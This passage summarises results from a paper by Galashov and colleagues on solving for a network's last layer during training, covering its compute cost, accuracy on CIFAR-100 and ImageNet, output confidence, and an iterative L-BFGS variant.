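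The solve slows training much more when the last layer is wide and the backbone shallow. With 4,096 features, a batch size of 2,048 and a one-layer backbone, a step took almost 12 times as long as in ordinary training. In the earlier case with 4,096 features and batches of 32, training took 2.4 times as long, but most of that slowdown looks avoidable. The rearranged formula gives the same weights from a 32-by-32 system, which takes about 4 million multiplications to form and solve, compared with about 23 billion for the d-by-d form.

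The method also works for classifiers trained with squared loss. On CIFAR-100, a residual network with a solved last layer reached 68.6 per cent test accuracy, compared with 66.2 per cent for ordinary training with cross-entropy. A small vision transformer gained 2.4 percentage points with batches of 128 and 4.2 points with batches of 1,024. The networks with solved last layers were less confident: after rescaling the outputs to resemble probabilities, the highest value for a correct class was between 0.62 and 0.76, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. Galashov and colleagues think this could cause problems when there are many classes.

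On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the method beat ordinary training with squared loss but did worse than training with cross-entropy. Each method was run only once, with batches of 4,096. The paper suggests that cross-entropy may suit classification better, or that people have spent years tuning the usual training recipes to it.

Galashov and colleagues also tried solving for the last layer iteratively under cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, taking five L-BFGS steps on the last layer per batch raised the accuracy of cross-entropy training from 66.2 to 67.9 per cent, still below the 68.6 per cent reached with the squared-loss solve.
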